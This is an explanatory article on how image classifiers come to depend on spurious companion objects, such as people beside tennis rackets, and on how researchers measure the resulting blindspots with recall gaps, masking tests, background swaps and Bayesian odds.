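# Spurious objects and blindspots defined by absence in image classifiers

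## What are spurious objects and blindspots defined by absence?

An image classifier is a program that reports which kinds of object a picture contains. It learns from photographs that people have labelled, and it can learn to recognise one object partly by the presence of another. The standard example is the tennis racket. Most tennis rackets in commonly used training photographs appear with a person, so a classifier can do well by treating the person as a sign that a racket is near. It is then more likely to miss a racket photographed without a person, such as one leaning against a fence. Plumb, Ribeiro and Talwalkar (2021) measured this failure in a trained classifier in *Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations*.

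The person in this example is a spurious object. The classifier fails on pictures of "tennis rackets without people". These pictures form a blindspot defined by absence, which is a group of images described partly by what they lack.

### What a classifier outputs

A classifier outputs a confidence between 0 and 1 for each kind of object, or class. A confidence above a threshold, usually 0.5, counts as a detection, so 0.8 for "tennis racket" is a detection and 0.3 is not. To compute these confidences, the network first converts the image into a list of numbers called an embedding. Images that the network treats as similar have embeddings that are close together. A final step then computes the confidence for each class from the embedding alone. Anything in the image that affects the embedding, including a person, can therefore raise or lower the confidence for "tennis racket".

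Most research on spurious objects uses one of two collections of photographs. One is COCO, which Lin, Maire and colleagues (2014) introduced in *Microsoft COCO*. It has 328,000 photographs of everyday scenes, in which paid workers outlined objects of 91 common types. The photographs contain an average of 7.7 labelled objects each, and a classifier trained on them can predict separately whether each type is present.

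ImageNet is much larger, with 14.2 million images by August 2014. Its classes come from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning. The part researchers use most has 1,000 classes and exactly one label per image, as Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) describe in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*.

COCO's labels record that a photograph shows both a racket and a person, so anyone can find the photographs of rackets without people. An ImageNet label names only one object. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled ImageNet's validation images and found objects of more than one class in 33.3% of them. One image labelled "computer mouse" also shows a keyboard, a desk, a mobile phone and a T-shirt. They judged about 12% of the original labels to be wrong. The usual score on ImageNet is still top-1 accuracy, the share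 of images for which the model's most confident class matches the single label, so "keyboard" counts as an error for the mouse picture.

### Target objects and spurious objects

The target object, which Plumb, Ribeiro and Talwalkar call "Main", is the object the classifier is asked to detect. A spurious object is another object in the image, not part of the target, that the classifier uses as evidence for or against the target. For example, a classifier can use a person as evidence for a racket. Evidence against the target is rarer, but the same researchers found a classifier that treated a cat as a sign that the picture contained no tie.

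A classifier can legitimately use one object to recognise another. Lin and colleagues collected scenes with many objects to encourage "contextual reasoning", and they point out that many objects, such as sunglasses and mobile phones, are too small or too ambiguous to identify without their surroundings. Plumb, Ribeiro and Talwalkar reserve the word "spurious" for patterns that conflict with what people know about the subject and that do not carry over to other collections of images. Their software lists the strongest patterns, and a person then marks each one as spurious or valid, so the definition depends on human judgement. For example, a classifier that uses the presence of people to detect rackets works well on COCO, but whether this does harm depends on the photographs it is later used on.

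The word "artifact" causes some confusion here because researchers use it for two unrelated things. *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (Plumb, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) uses "spurious artifacts" to mean things that were in front of the camera. In its example, some dermatologists mark lesions with a surgical marker, and some skin cancer classifiers rely on the marking, which is a spurious object in the terms used above.

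Plumb, Ribeiro and Talwalkar, by contrast, use "artifact" for a mark left by editing. They test classifiers with counterfactual images, which are copies of a photograph with one object added or removed. Removing a person by covering them may leave a grey box in the picture, and a racket pasted into a new scene may appear somewhere no racket would be. "Editing trace" is a clearer name for such marks. The distinction matters in practice because a classifier may react to the grey box rather than to the person's absence.

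### Four groups of images and two gaps

Given a target object and a spurious object, every image contains both, only the target, only the spurious object, or neither. The table shows these four groups, with made-up numbers, for a hypothetical classifier that detects computer keyboards and partly relies on the mouse beside them.

| Group | Keyboard (target) | Mouse (spurious) | Images | Correct | Accuracy |
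|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | yes | yes | 400 | 380 | 95% |
| Target only | yes | no | 100 | 60 | 60% |
| Spurious only | no | yes | 100 | 90 | 90% |
| Neither | no | no | 1,400 | 1,386 | 99% |

The classifier is right on 1,916 of the 2,000 images, an accuracy of 95.8%. The 100 images of a keyboard without a mouse make up only 5% of the total but account for 40 of the 84 errors. The high overall accuracy hides this failure because the group is small and the 1,400 easy images with neither object dominate the count.

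Recall is a more telling number. It is the share of images containing the target in which the classifier detects it, here 440 out of 500, or 88%. Recall ignores the images without a keyboard, but it still mixes keyboards that have a mouse beside them with keyboards that do not. Plumb, Ribeiro and Talwalkar therefore compare the groups directly, with two differences:

- The recall gap is the accuracy on images with both objects minus the accuracy on images with the target only. In the example it is 95 − 60 = 35 percentage points.
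- The hallucination gap is the accuracy on images with neither object minus the accuracy on images with the spurious object only. In the example it is 99 − 90 = 9 points. It measures how much more often the classifier reports a keyboard that is not there when a mouse is in view.

The recall gap also indicates how fragile the overall recall is. Let $w$ be the share of keyboard images that also show a mouse. Then

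$$\text{recall} = \text{accuracy on target only} + w \times \text{recall gap}.$$

With $w = 0.8$, as in the table, recall is 60 + 0.8 × 35 = 88%. In an office full of laptops, where perhaps one keyboard in ten has a mouse next to it, the same classifier's recall would be 60 + 0.1 × 35 = 63.5%, only because fewer of the keyboards photographed have a mouse beside them. A classifier with a recall gap of zero would have the same recall in both cases.

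A small hallucination gap can matter a great deal when the spurious object is common. Plumb, Ribeiro and Talwalkar found that people appear in 54% of COCO's images and tennis rackets in 3%. In 100,000 images with those proportions, more than 50,000 would show a person and no racket. If a classifier reported a racket in 1% of those, it would produce over 500 false detections, compared with about 3,000 images that do contain a racket.

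Both gaps can be positive or negative, depending on whether the classifier treats the spurious object as evidence for or against the object it is detecting. If it treats a cat as evidence against a tie, for example, it does worse on images with both objects than on images with only the tie, and the recall gap is negative.

The gaps should be measured on unedited photographs, as Plumb, Ribeiro and Talwalkar did, because traces of editing could raise or lower a classifier's accuracy. The target-only group is often tiny because the two objects usually appear together. Plumb and colleagues searched the web for more pictures until each group had at least 30. With 30 images, an accuracy of 60% has a standard error of about 9 points, so a modest gap between small groups may be due to chance.

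### What counts as a blindspot

The four groups presuppose that someone has already named the spurious object. The idea of a blindspot is more general. Plumb, Johnson and colleagues start from a classifier $f$ and a set of labelled images $D$. A blindspot is a subset $\Psi$ of $D$ that meets two conditions. It must be coherent, which means that a concept people can understand unites its images, and the classifier must do much worse on it than on everything else:

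$$p(f, \Psi) \ll p(f, D \setminus \Psi).$$

Here $p$ is a measure of performance such as recall, and $D \setminus \Psi$ is the set of images in $D$ that are not in $\Psi$. Other researchers use "error slice" or "systematic error" to mean much the same thing.

Without the first condition, the set of all images the classifier gets wrong would count as a blindspot. Accuracy on that set would be zero, but nobody could describe what the images have in common or predict the next failure. A blindspot also has to include every image that fits its description, including those the classifier gets right. Plumb, Johnson and colleagues give the example of a classifier that is right on 90% of "zebras with people". Someone who saw only the other 10% would conclude that it always fails on such pictures.

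For the keyboard classifier, "keyboards without a mouse" fits the definition of a blindspot. Recall is 60% on these images and 95% on the other keyboard images, a recall gap of 35 percentage points.

A group can also be compared with all the data, including the group itself. *GH-ESD* (2025), a paper on finding error slices in tasks such as object detection, describes the traditional test this way: a group counts as an error slice if its average error exceeds the average over all the data by more than a chosen threshold. The keyboard classifier misses 40% of keyboards without a mouse and 12% of keyboards overall, so this comparison gives a difference of 28 points instead of 35. If half of all keyboard images lacked a mouse, the overall miss rate would rise to 22.5% and the difference would shrink to 17.5 points, although the classifier would still miss 40% of the group. Comparing the group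 with the rest of the data avoids this problem, because the group's own errors no longer raise the average it is compared with.

*A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation* (2026), which deals with medical images, also compares a group of images with the rest, but within one class at a time. It compares the error rate on images that have some attribute with the error rate on images of the same class that lack it. This comes closest to the recall gap, but it is worded as if the failures occur in images with the attribute. For rackets and people, they occur in the images without it.

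### Presence and absence

Plumb, Johnson and colleagues looked at two necktie blindspots of one COCO classifier, "ties with cats" and "ties without people". Cats and people have opposite effects on recall. A cat counts as evidence against a tie, so the classifier misses more ties when a cat is present, while a person counts as evidence for a tie, so it misses more when no person is present.

"Ties with cats" and "ties without people" are very different sets of images. Every picture in "ties with cats" shows a tie and a cat, and anyone looking through the pictures would notice the cats within seconds. "Ties without people" is a complement, made up of the pictures of ties that remain after those with people are removed. These pictures need not have anything in common besides the tie, which could be on a hanger, in a shop window or around the neck of a stuffed animal.

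Real images support this. Plumb, Johnson and colleagues note that "ties with cats" is a subset of "ties without people", and that the images of cats wearing ties lie apart from the rest of that group in the classifier's embedding. According to Plumb, Ribeiro and Talwalkar's figures for COCO, about 5% of tie images contain no person and about 1% contain a cat, so cats would appear in roughly a fifth of the tie images without people.

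Plumb, Johnson and colleagues also examined the COCO blindspot "cups without dining tables", which is just as mixed. It includes cups in bathrooms, in living rooms or bedrooms, and in sports stadiums, and the classifier's confidence varied across these scenes.

A group defined by absence, such as "ties without people", still counts as coherent under the definition because anyone can understand the concept and apply it to a new photograph. The images do not have to resemble one another. Images grouped by the presence of an object normally have some resemblance because they all contain that object, but a group defined by absence need have nothing in common beyond the target.

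This matters for blindspot discovery methods, which take a classifier and a set of labelled images and return groups of images as candidate blindspots. Plumb, Johnson and colleagues study methods that search for these groups in an embedding, where similar images are close together. They expect a method to return the cats in ties separately from the other ties without people. Their tests on COCO use induced blindspots, which researchers deliberately create in a classifier by mislabelling chosen training images. Some of these blindspots are defined by absence, such as "bicycles without a backpack".

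## How can one show that a classifier depends on a second object?

A recall gap means that a classifier misses more rackets when no person is in the picture, but the missing person may not be the reason. Photographs of rackets without people may also be darker, or show the racket smaller or from an unusual angle. A more direct test is to take a photograph of a racket and a person, hide the person, and see whether the classifier still detects the racket.

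### Covering the second object

Plumb and colleagues built this test into software called SPIRE (Spurious Pattern Identification and REpair). It relies on the object outlines that come with collections such as COCO. For each pair of a target object and another object, SPIRE does the following:

1. It collects the images that contain both objects.
2. It makes a copy of each image with a grey box over the second object, taking care not to cover the target.
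3. It runs the classifier on the original and the copy, and records whether the answer for the target changes.
4. It computes the share of images for which the answer changed.

If $B$ is the set of images with both objects, $x'$ is the covered copy of image $x$, and $f$ gives the classifier's yes-or-no answer for the target, this share is

$$\text{change rate} = \frac{\text{number of images } x \text{ in } B \text{ with } f(x') \neq f(x)}{\text{number of images in } B}.$$

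SPIRE then sorts the pairs by change rate to produce the list of patterns that a person judges.

For rackets and people, the change rate is 63%. Results on the unedited photographs also suggest that the classifier relies on people to detect rackets. It is right on 86.6% of the images with a racket and a person but on only 41.2% of those with a racket and no person, a recall gap of 45.4 points.

The hallucination gap for the same pair is only 0.5 points. The classifier is right on 99.5% of the images with a person and no racket, and it never falsely detects a racket in an image without a person. Yet roughly 40% of all its errors on rackets come from images with a person and no racket, because COCO contains so many of them. In 100,000 images with COCO's proportions, roughly 51,000 would show a person and no racket, and an error rate of 0.5% would give about 255 false detections. About 2,970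 would show both, and the classifier would miss some 400 of those rackets. Only about 30 would show a racket alone, and the classifier would miss about 18 of them. Its accuracy is by far the worst on this last group, but the group contributes only around 3% of the errors, so a random sample of errors would contain few examples from it.

Plumb and colleagues ran the search on a classifier trained on all of COCO. About 2,700 pairs had at least 25 training images showing both objects, and 29 of these had a change rate of 40% or more. Some of the 29 are easy to guess, such as forks and dining tables or frisbees and people, while others, such as dogs and sheep or birds and sheep, are less obvious. For ties and for frisbees, the classifier depends on more than one other object. The test also works when the target is a kind of scene. For a classifier that separates pictures of runways from pictures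 of streets, covering the aeroplanes on a runway changed the answer 50.7% of the time.

The 29 pairs are the strong patterns under a chosen cut-off of 40%, and there may be many weaker ones. The change rate only counts answers that cross the detection threshold, so a fall in confidence from 0.51 to 0.49 when the person disappears counts as a change, but a fall from 0.95 to 0.55 does not.

The researchers also tested the change rate on associations they controlled. For each of 13 pairs of objects, they trained small classifiers on selections of COCO images in which the two objects appeared together more or less often. For eight pairs, accuracy on a balanced mix of images fell as the association became stronger in either direction, which indicates that the classifier had come to depend on the second object. The change rate generally varied more with the association in these eight pairs than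 in the other five.

### Objects that count against the target

The change rate counts both lost and gained detections. When SPIRE covers the person beside a racket, the classifier usually stops detecting the racket, but covering a cat beside a tie may lead it to detect a tie it had missed. Plumb and colleagues call the second kind of dependence a negative spurious pattern and report that earlier methods found only positive ones.

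A negative pattern leads to a blindspot defined by presence, such as "ties with cats". The sign of the gaps on unedited photographs distinguishes negative patterns from positive ones, which the change rate alone does not. Across the 29 pairs, the gaps were generally positive when the two objects appeared together more often than expected by chance, and negative when they appeared together less often.

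SPIRE is probably worse at finding negative patterns than positive ones. It starts from images that contain both objects, and the objects in a negative pattern rarely appear together. SPIRE skips any pair with fewer than 25 such images, however strong the pattern. Plumb and colleagues suggest starting from other groups of images as well. One could, for example, paste cats into photographs of ties and count how many detections disappear.

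### Comparing real photographs

Covering objects requires outlines, which most collections of photographs lack. Singh, Mahajan and colleagues (2020), in *Don't Judge an Object by Its Context*, used a measurement that needs only a list of the objects in each image. They trained a classifier on 80% of the training images and ran it on the remaining 20%. For a target $b$ and another object $z$, they then computed

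$$\text{bias}(b, z) = \frac{\text{average confidence in } b \text{ on images with } b \text{ and } z}{\text{average confidence in } b \text{ on images with } b \text{ but not } z}.$$

If the classifier's average confidence in "ski" were 0.8 when a person is present and 0.4 when nobody is, the ratio would be 2. For each target, the researchers considered only companion objects that appear with it at least 10–20% of the time, depending on the collection, and picked the one with the highest ratio. They then kept the 20 pairs with the highest ratios.

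This procedure cannot find the negative pattern in which a cat's presence makes the classifier less likely to detect a tie. Negative patterns have ratios below 1, so a search for high ratios ranks them last. Cats also appear in too few tie pictures to meet the minimum.

Singh and colleagues then tested the classifier on the 20 targets with and without their companions. They scored it by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and is high when the classifier ranks images containing the object above images without it. The score was 66.2 with the companions and 24.5 without them.

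Part of this difference may come from the score. Average precision tends to be lower when the object is rare among the test images, even if the classifier recognises it equally well, and targets without their companions are very rare. In the version of COCO that Singh and colleagues used, 2,209 images show skis with a person and 29 show skis without one. Their results on photographs of clothing do not have this problem, because they scored those by recall. The targets there were attributes such as "trapeze", a garment cut that often appears with "striped". The classifier had the right attribute among its three most confident answers 17.8% of the time when the usual companion was present and 4.9% when it was not.

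*[Re] Don't Judge an Object by Its Context* (2021) repeated the experiments, including those on attributes of animals. In 15 of the 16 attribute pairs for which it lists both results, the ordinary classifier again scored higher with the companion than without it, usually by a wide margin. The exception was "spots" with "long leg", where the original scores were 61.8 with the companion and 43.8 without it, and the repeated scores were 42.6 and 46.9. The effect seems to hold in general, but the result for any single pair can depend on the training run.

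A high ratio still does not show that the classifier depends on the companion. Singh and colleagues point out that skateboards photographed without a person appear from a wider range of angles. They also found that the pictures the classifier still got wrong after they tried to correct the dependence were often badly lit or showed the object very small. If such pictures are more common among skateboards or microwaves photographed alone, the ratio will be high even for a classifier that ignores the companion.

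### Filling the gap with a plausible background

Editing avoids this problem but introduces another, since a grey box is itself unusual in a photograph. In *Not Using the Car to See the Sidewalk*, Shetty, Schiele and Fritz (2018) removed objects with an in-painting network, which fills a hole in a picture with plausible background. They removed only objects covering less than 30% of the image, because the network has to generate too much of the picture when the hole is larger.

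Shetty and colleagues compare the effect of removing the target object with that of removing another object. Suppose a photograph shows a desk with a keyboard, a monitor and a mouse. One edited copy has the keyboard removed, a second the monitor, and a third the mouse. A classifier that recognises keyboards by their appearance should give "keyboard" a lower score on the first copy than on either of the others. If it does not, they count a violation.

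A COCO classifier with ordinary overall accuracy violated this condition in 34% of cases. Its overall performance on a class said little about whether it would. The classifier for "mouse" had an average precision of 0.88 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is very good, and violated the condition more than 90% of the time. "Keyboard", "sink" and "tennis racket" also combined high average precision with violations in over half of cases. In one photograph the score for "keyboard" was 4.67 after the keyboard had gone and 1.99 when the keyboard was still there but the monitors had gone. (These are raw scores, before conversion to a confidence between 0 and 1.)

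The 34% figure is strict because it counts a violation if any one of the copies that keep the target scores lower than the copy without it, so a photograph with ten other objects has ten chances to produce a violation. When Shetty and colleagues compared the copy without the target against the average of the others, the rate fell to 24%. A violation is not necessarily an error, because both scores may lie on the same side of the detection threshold. It does show that removing some other object reduces the classifier's score more than removing the target does, which is hard to explain unless the classifier depends heavily on that object. The test misses negative patterns. If a cat's presence lowers the score for "tie", removing the cat raises that score and so cannot cause a violation.

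Shetty and colleagues applied the same idea to semantic segmentation, in which a model labels every pixel of an image. They removed one object and measured how much the regions the model marked as other objects overlapped with the true regions (1 is a perfect match). Removing cars changed the result for roads in 21% of images and for sidewalks in 22%. In unedited photographs, the overlap for roads was 0.86 in the 258 with cars and 0.68 in the 149 without. For sidewalks, it was 0.67 with cars and 0.40 without. The model apparently used cars to tell roads from sidewalks, which the researchers note could be catastrophic in a self-driving car.

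Some of these dependences are reasonable. Removing a plant changed the result for its pot in 50% of images, often because the model then labelled the empty pot as a bin, and the two look rather similar.

### Swapping the background

Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, measured how much classifiers depend on the whole background. They sorted part of ImageNet into nine broad classes, such as dogs, birds, insects and vehicles. They cut the main object out of each test image and pasted it onto the background of another image. In one test set, that other image came from the same class, so an insect might appear on a leaf from another insect picture. In the other set, it came from a class chosen at random.

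Cutting and pasting leaves rough edges in both sets, so the difference in accuracy between them should reflect the background's content rather than the editing. The difference was 6 to 14 points for classifiers trained on ImageNet and 13 to 22 points for classifiers trained only on the nine classes.

The results for ResNet-50, a widely used network, show how much this control matters. Trained on ImageNet, it correctly classified 96.2% of the original images, 82.3% of those with a new background of the same class, and 76.3% of those with a random background. The change of class therefore accounts for 6 points. Comparing the originals directly with the random backgrounds would give a drop of about 20 points, but almost 14 of those were lost even when the class of the background stayed the same.

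Xiao and colleagues also found that classifiers trained only on backgrounds, with the objects removed, were right 40–50% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. They estimate that a classifier trained on the nine classes needs the background to be right on about 35% of images. This estimate is less secure than the others because it counts images that the classifier gets right in the original but wrong after the object is moved to a random background, and the editing alone causes some of those errors. They also found that some background can fool the classifier on 87.5% of objects. This is a worst case, since they searched for the most misleading background for each object, and ordinary photographs would rarely have backgrounds that misleading.

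The main limitation for studying spurious objects is that the test treats everything outside the target as background. It can show that a classifier uses something around a dog to recognise it, but not whether that is a lead, a sofa or the grass. SPIRE and the test of Shetty and colleagues can identify which object it is.

### Real photographs against edited ones

Plumb and colleagues use edited images to find the patterns because the two versions of an image differ only in what the editor changed, whereas two groups of real photographs will probably differ in other ways too. They measure the resulting performance gaps on unedited photographs, partly because a classifier retrained on edited images could learn to exploit traces left by the editing.

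They also checked whether grey boxes alone could explain the 29 patterns. Over the pairs in the search, covering the second object changed the answer 10.0% of the time on average, with a median of 7.7%, so the mere presence of a grey box is unlikely to explain a rate above 40%. The check would be stronger if it took size into account, because a box over a person covers far more of a typical picture than a box over a fork and may also hide useful surroundings. Comparing a box over the person with a box of the same size elsewhere in the image would separate the effect of hiding the person from the effect of the box itself.

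The racket figures suggest that the grey boxes may do some harm of their own. If nearly all of the 63% of answers that changed were lost detections, the classifier would be right on only about 24% of the covered images (86.6 − 63), compared with 41.2% of the real photographs without people. Another possible explanation is that rackets photographed alone are easier to see than rackets in play, which are often small or blurred. We can't tell from these numbers which explanation is right, but under either one the classifier depends heavily on the person.

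In-painting leaves a less obvious trace than a grey box, and Shetty and colleagues give a good argument that these traces did not produce their segmentation results. Each class was sensitive to the removal of a few particular objects and hardly affected by the removal of others, whereas traces would have disturbed the model whichever object was removed. Xiao and colleagues still avoided in-painting networks, because these networks have learned from photographs which things go together. A network filling a hole in a picture of a flower might well put an insect there, restoring the evidence that the researchers wanted to remove.

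Another precaution is to use several kinds of edit. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026), a study of how recognition declines in unfamiliar surroundings, places objects cut from photographs on plain black, white and random-noise backgrounds. A result that holds on all three is unlikely to be caused by one particular background.

The evidence is most convincing when both kinds agree. For rackets and people, and for roads and cars, removing the second object from a picture changes the model's output, and the model also does worse on real photographs that never contained it.

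### Why a saliency map can mislead

Many people would start with a saliency map, a picture that highlights the pixels to which the classifier's confidence is most sensitive. It requires neither outlines nor edited images. If the map highlights the racket but not the person, they would naturally conclude that the classifier is using the racket.

Plumb and colleagues show a photograph for which this conclusion is wrong. The saliency map suggests that the classifier does not rely on the player. But when they removed the player, the classifier no longer detected the racket, and when they removed the racket and left the player, it still detected a racket. A standard saliency map can miss this dependence because it measures how the confidence responds to very small changes in each pixel. A classifier can be insensitive to small changes in a person's appearance while still depending on whether a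 person is present.

Saliency maps also describe one image at a time, so someone looking for a pattern has to interpret many maps and decide whether the interpretations show one. SPIRE replaces this process with one number per pair of objects.

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested explanation methods more systematically. They put known spurious signals into training images and confirmed that the resulting models relied on them. They then applied methods that highlight parts of the image, methods that test whether a model uses a given concept, and methods that list the training images with the most influence on an answer. The methods were ineffective when the user did not already know what signal to look for, especially when the signal was hard to see, such as a blurred background. The highlighting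 methods also gave false alarms for models that did not use the spurious signal.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) reaches a partly different conclusion, stated in its full title, that "Some Post-Hoc Explanations May be Effective" for the same task. It also studies signals that the user does not know in advance, and compares explanations of models that rely on a spurious signal with explanations of models that do not. This is a sensible way to test whether an explanation carries any information about the signal, but someone auditing a single classifier usually has no clean version to compare it with, so the disagreement matters less in practice than the two titles suggest. A visible spurious object, such as a person, is an easier case than a blur, but a saliency map is still better used for suggesting which object to remove than for deciding whether the classifier depends on it.

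### Newer methods for transformers and closed models

Most of these studies test convolutional networks, which need a complete grid of pixels, so something has to fill the hole where an object was removed. A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and turns each into a list of numbers called a token, and it can run with some tokens missing. Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, use this to remove part of an image without filling the hole.

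Their transformers divide each image into 196 patches, each represented by a token. They drop one token, record how far the confidence in the correct class falls, and put the token back before dropping the next. Their main score is the largest fall caused by a token outside the box that marks the target, divided by the largest fall caused by a token inside it. A score above 1 means that the most influential token lies outside the box.

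Kang and colleagues applied this to ImageNet's validation images, leaving out 11,221 in which the box covers nearly the whole image. They tested three transformers with the same design but different training. On images that all three classified correctly, the model trained with labels had an average score of 0.64. DINO and MAE, which first learn from images without labels, averaged 0.35 and 0.68. Dependence on the surroundings therefore varies with the training method, not only with the network's design. Some classes scored far higher than average, such as "puck" (3.84) and "ping-pong ball" (3.35) for the model trained with labels. In many sports pictures, the models concentrated on the person rather than the ball.

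A high score does not always mean that the classifier relies on something spurious. The highest for that model was "space bar", at 4.99, but a space bar is surrounded by the rest of the keyboard, which few people would call spurious. Kang and colleagues accept that the box is only a rough guide to what belongs to the target. The method may also underestimate the importance of large objects. A person can cover dozens of patches, and with one missing the classifier still has the others, so each patch may look unimportant even if the classifier needs the person. Dropping all the person's tokens at once would come closer to SPIRE's test, without the grey box.

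Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, instead examine the transformer's internal computations. They train a second model to imitate these computations using only a small number of active features for each image. Many of these features correspond to something recognisable, such as "wheels" or "windows". The second model's weights show how strongly each feature feeds into later ones, and the researchers call the resulting diagram a concept circuit. A circuit can describe the transformer in general or how it reached its answer on a single image.

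To test this more generally, researchers took 50 ImageNet classes, found the ten features most strongly linked to each class, and replaced each feature's activity with its average. Accuracy fell from 0.60 to 0.22 for CLIP, a model trained on images with captions, from 0.70 to 0.44 for a transformer trained with labels, and only from 0.76 to 0.62 for DINO. Replacing randomly chosen features made little difference. The links therefore reflect something the models use, though less completely for DINO.

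A concept circuit could reveal a link from "person" to "tennis racket" that nobody had thought to look for, and it needs no outlines. Chen and colleagues propose finding shortcuts automatically by comparing the strength of a link with how often its two features are active together. But a link does not show how many rackets the classifier misses when no person is present. The method also multiplies each link by how often both features are active in the same image, to remove links between unrelated features. This probably hides negative patterns because a cat and a tie, for example, rarely appear in the same image.

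All of these methods need access to the model's internals or to labelled photographs, but companies often offer a classifier only as an online service that accepts an image and returns confidences. *UNBOX* (Carnemolla, Russo and colleagues, 2026) presents a search designed for this situation. An image generator turns a short written description into a picture, and the classifier returns its confidence in the chosen class. One language model then suggests how to change the description, based on whether the confidence is rising or falling and how far it still has to go, and another rewrites it. After many rounds, the search returns the words that appeared in the most successful descriptions.

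If the words for "tennis racket" included "player" and "court", that would be good reason to suspect that the classifier depends on people, but not proof. The search selects words that raise the confidence, without a test of whether a racket alone would be enough. Image generators also learn from photographs, so they may draw a player beside a racket when the description mentions only the racket. Because the search selects only for higher confidence, it has no direct way to find an object that lowers it, such as a cat. Carnemolla and colleagues report that the search performs competitively with methods that have full access to the model, on ImageNet and on two collections often used to study spurious patterns. Someone who suspects a particular object could then run SPIRE's test by sending the service photographs with and without that object and counting how often the answer changes.

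## Why does a classifier learn this, and why does it fail when the object is missing?

Almost every tennis racket in COCO appears with a person, so a picture with nobody in it is very unlikely to show a racket. A classifier that learns this needs much stronger visual evidence to detect a racket in a scene without people. COCO's statistics are enough to estimate how much stronger, and whether a given companion object should matter mainly when it is absent or when it is present.

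### What a missing person does to the odds

Training pushes a classifier's confidence towards the true frequency of the object. If a group of training images looks the same to the classifier and 20% of them contain a racket, a confidence of 0.2 gives the lowest average training error on that group. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, therefore gives a benchmark for how much the presence of a person in the image should change the classifier's confidence that it contains a racket.

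Rackets appear in 3% of COCO's images and people in 54%, and Plumb and colleagues also report that 99% of the racket images contain a person. The share among images without a racket follows from these figures:

$$P(\text{person} \mid \text{no racket}) = \frac{0.54 - 0.03 \times 0.99}{0.97} \approx 0.53.$$

Bayes' rule is easiest to apply to odds, which are the probability that a racket is present divided by the probability that it is not. Before anyone looks at the picture, the odds are 0.03/0.97, or about 1 to 32. Each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by its frequency in images with a racket divided by its frequency in images without one:

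$$\text{person: } \frac{0.99}{0.53} \approx 1.9 \qquad\qquad \text{no person: } \frac{0.01}{0.47} \approx 0.02.$$

Seeing a person nearly doubles the odds of a racket. Seeing nobody divides them by about 47.

The racket's appearance also multiplies the odds. Suppose this multiplier is independent of whether a person is present, both among images with a racket and among images without one. For the confidence to reach 0.5, the multiplier must then be about 17 when a person is present and about 1,500 when nobody is, which is about 90 times as large.

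Suppose the visible part of a half-hidden racket is 100 times more common in images with rackets than in images without them. The classifier's confidence that there is a racket should then be 0.85 with a person in the picture, which counts as a detection, but 0.06 without a person, although the racket looks exactly the same.

Plumb and colleagues publish the percentages but not this calculation. The direction of the effect is much more certain than its size. The factor of 90 is sensitive to rounding. If the true share of racket images with a person is 98.5%, the factor is about 60, and if it is 99.5%, about 180. Independence is also only an approximation, since a racket in play is more likely to be blurred than one leaning against a fence.

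### Why absence matters for some pairs and presence for others

The same calculation works for other pairs in which SPIRE found a strong dependence. The last two columns give the factor by which to multiply the target's odds when the second object is present or absent.

| Target | Second object | Images with target | Images with second object | Target images with second object | Multiplier if present | Multiplier if absent |
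|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tennis racket | Person | 3% | 54% | 99% | 1.9 | 0.02 |
| Tie | Person | 3% | 54% | 95% | 1.8 | 0.11 |
| Frisbee | Person | 2% | 54% | 83% | 1.6 | 0.36 |
| Fork | Dining table | 3% | 10% | 76% | 9.5 | 0.26 |
| Frisbee | Dog | 2% | 4% | 24% | 6.7 | 0.79 |
| Tie | Cat | 3% | 4% | 1% | 0.3 | 1.03 |
| Toothbrush | Person | 1% | 54% | 54% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Bird | Sheep | 3% | 1% | 1% | 1.0 | 1.0 |

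The 1% figure for ties and cats is too coarse for the calculation, so the multipliers in that row use a more precise figure from Plumb and colleagues, who report that cats are 66% rarer in tie images than in COCO as a whole.

Even if every racket came with a person, seeing a person would multiply the odds of a racket by only 1/0.53, or about 1.9, because people also appear in 53% of the images without rackets. By contrast, the multiplier for the absence of a person approaches zero as rackets without people become rarer, which is why "tennis rackets without people" is such a severe blindspot.

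Dogs and frisbees show the opposite pattern. A dog multiplies the odds of a frisbee by 6.7 because dogs are rare elsewhere in COCO. But 76% of frisbee images have no dog, so the absence of a dog reduces the odds only slightly. A companion's presence matters more than its absence when it appears only occasionally with the object, and the reverse is true when it is nearly always there. Forks and dining tables fall in between, with large effects in both directions.

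Cats and ties also fit this account. A cat cuts the odds of a tie to about a third, but the absence of a cat barely changes them, since most images have no cat.

Images of a racket without a person are so rare in COCO that a classifier could miss the racket in all of them and lose only 0.03 percentage points of accuracy. Training therefore provides little signal to correct the classifier's dependence on people.

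### Correlation is neither sufficient nor necessary

Bayes' rule describes what would be useful for a classifier to learn, but a classifier can learn something quite different. Plumb and colleagues found this with the 13 pairs of objects whose association they controlled.

They chose every pair with at least 100 test images in each of the four groups. For each pair, they built training sets of 2,000 images, with the target in half of the images and the second object in half. Across the sets, they varied the share of images with the second object that also contained the target, from 2.5% to 97.5%. At 50%, the second object carries no information about the target. At 97.5%, 975 images contain both objects, 975 contain neither, 25 contain only the target, and 25 contain only the second object.

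At that end of the range, training strongly rewards using the second object, which multiplies the odds of the target by 39 when present and divides them by 39 when absent. To make up for a missing second object, the evidence from the target itself would have to be about 1,500 times stronger, compared with 90 times for rackets in COCO. Yet for 5 of the 13 pairs, accuracy on a balanced mix of images hardly fell as the correlation approached this level.

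One plausible reason is that the targets in these five pairs are easy to recognise. If a classifier can identify a target from its appearance alone, the second object adds nothing. All the classifiers also started from ResNet-18, a small version of ResNet-50, pretrained on ImageNet, so they could probably recognise many objects before they saw the skewed images. The result shows that any dependence on the second object reduced accuracy only a little, but the classifiers may still have used it.

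The bottom two rows of the table show that a classifier can also depend on an object that is almost uncorrelated with the target. People appear in 54% of toothbrush images and in 54% of COCO's images overall, and sheep are about as common in bird images as elsewhere. A person or a sheep on its own therefore gives almost no information about whether the target is present. But in images that contained the target and the other object, covering the person or the sheep changed the classifier's answer at least 40% of the time.

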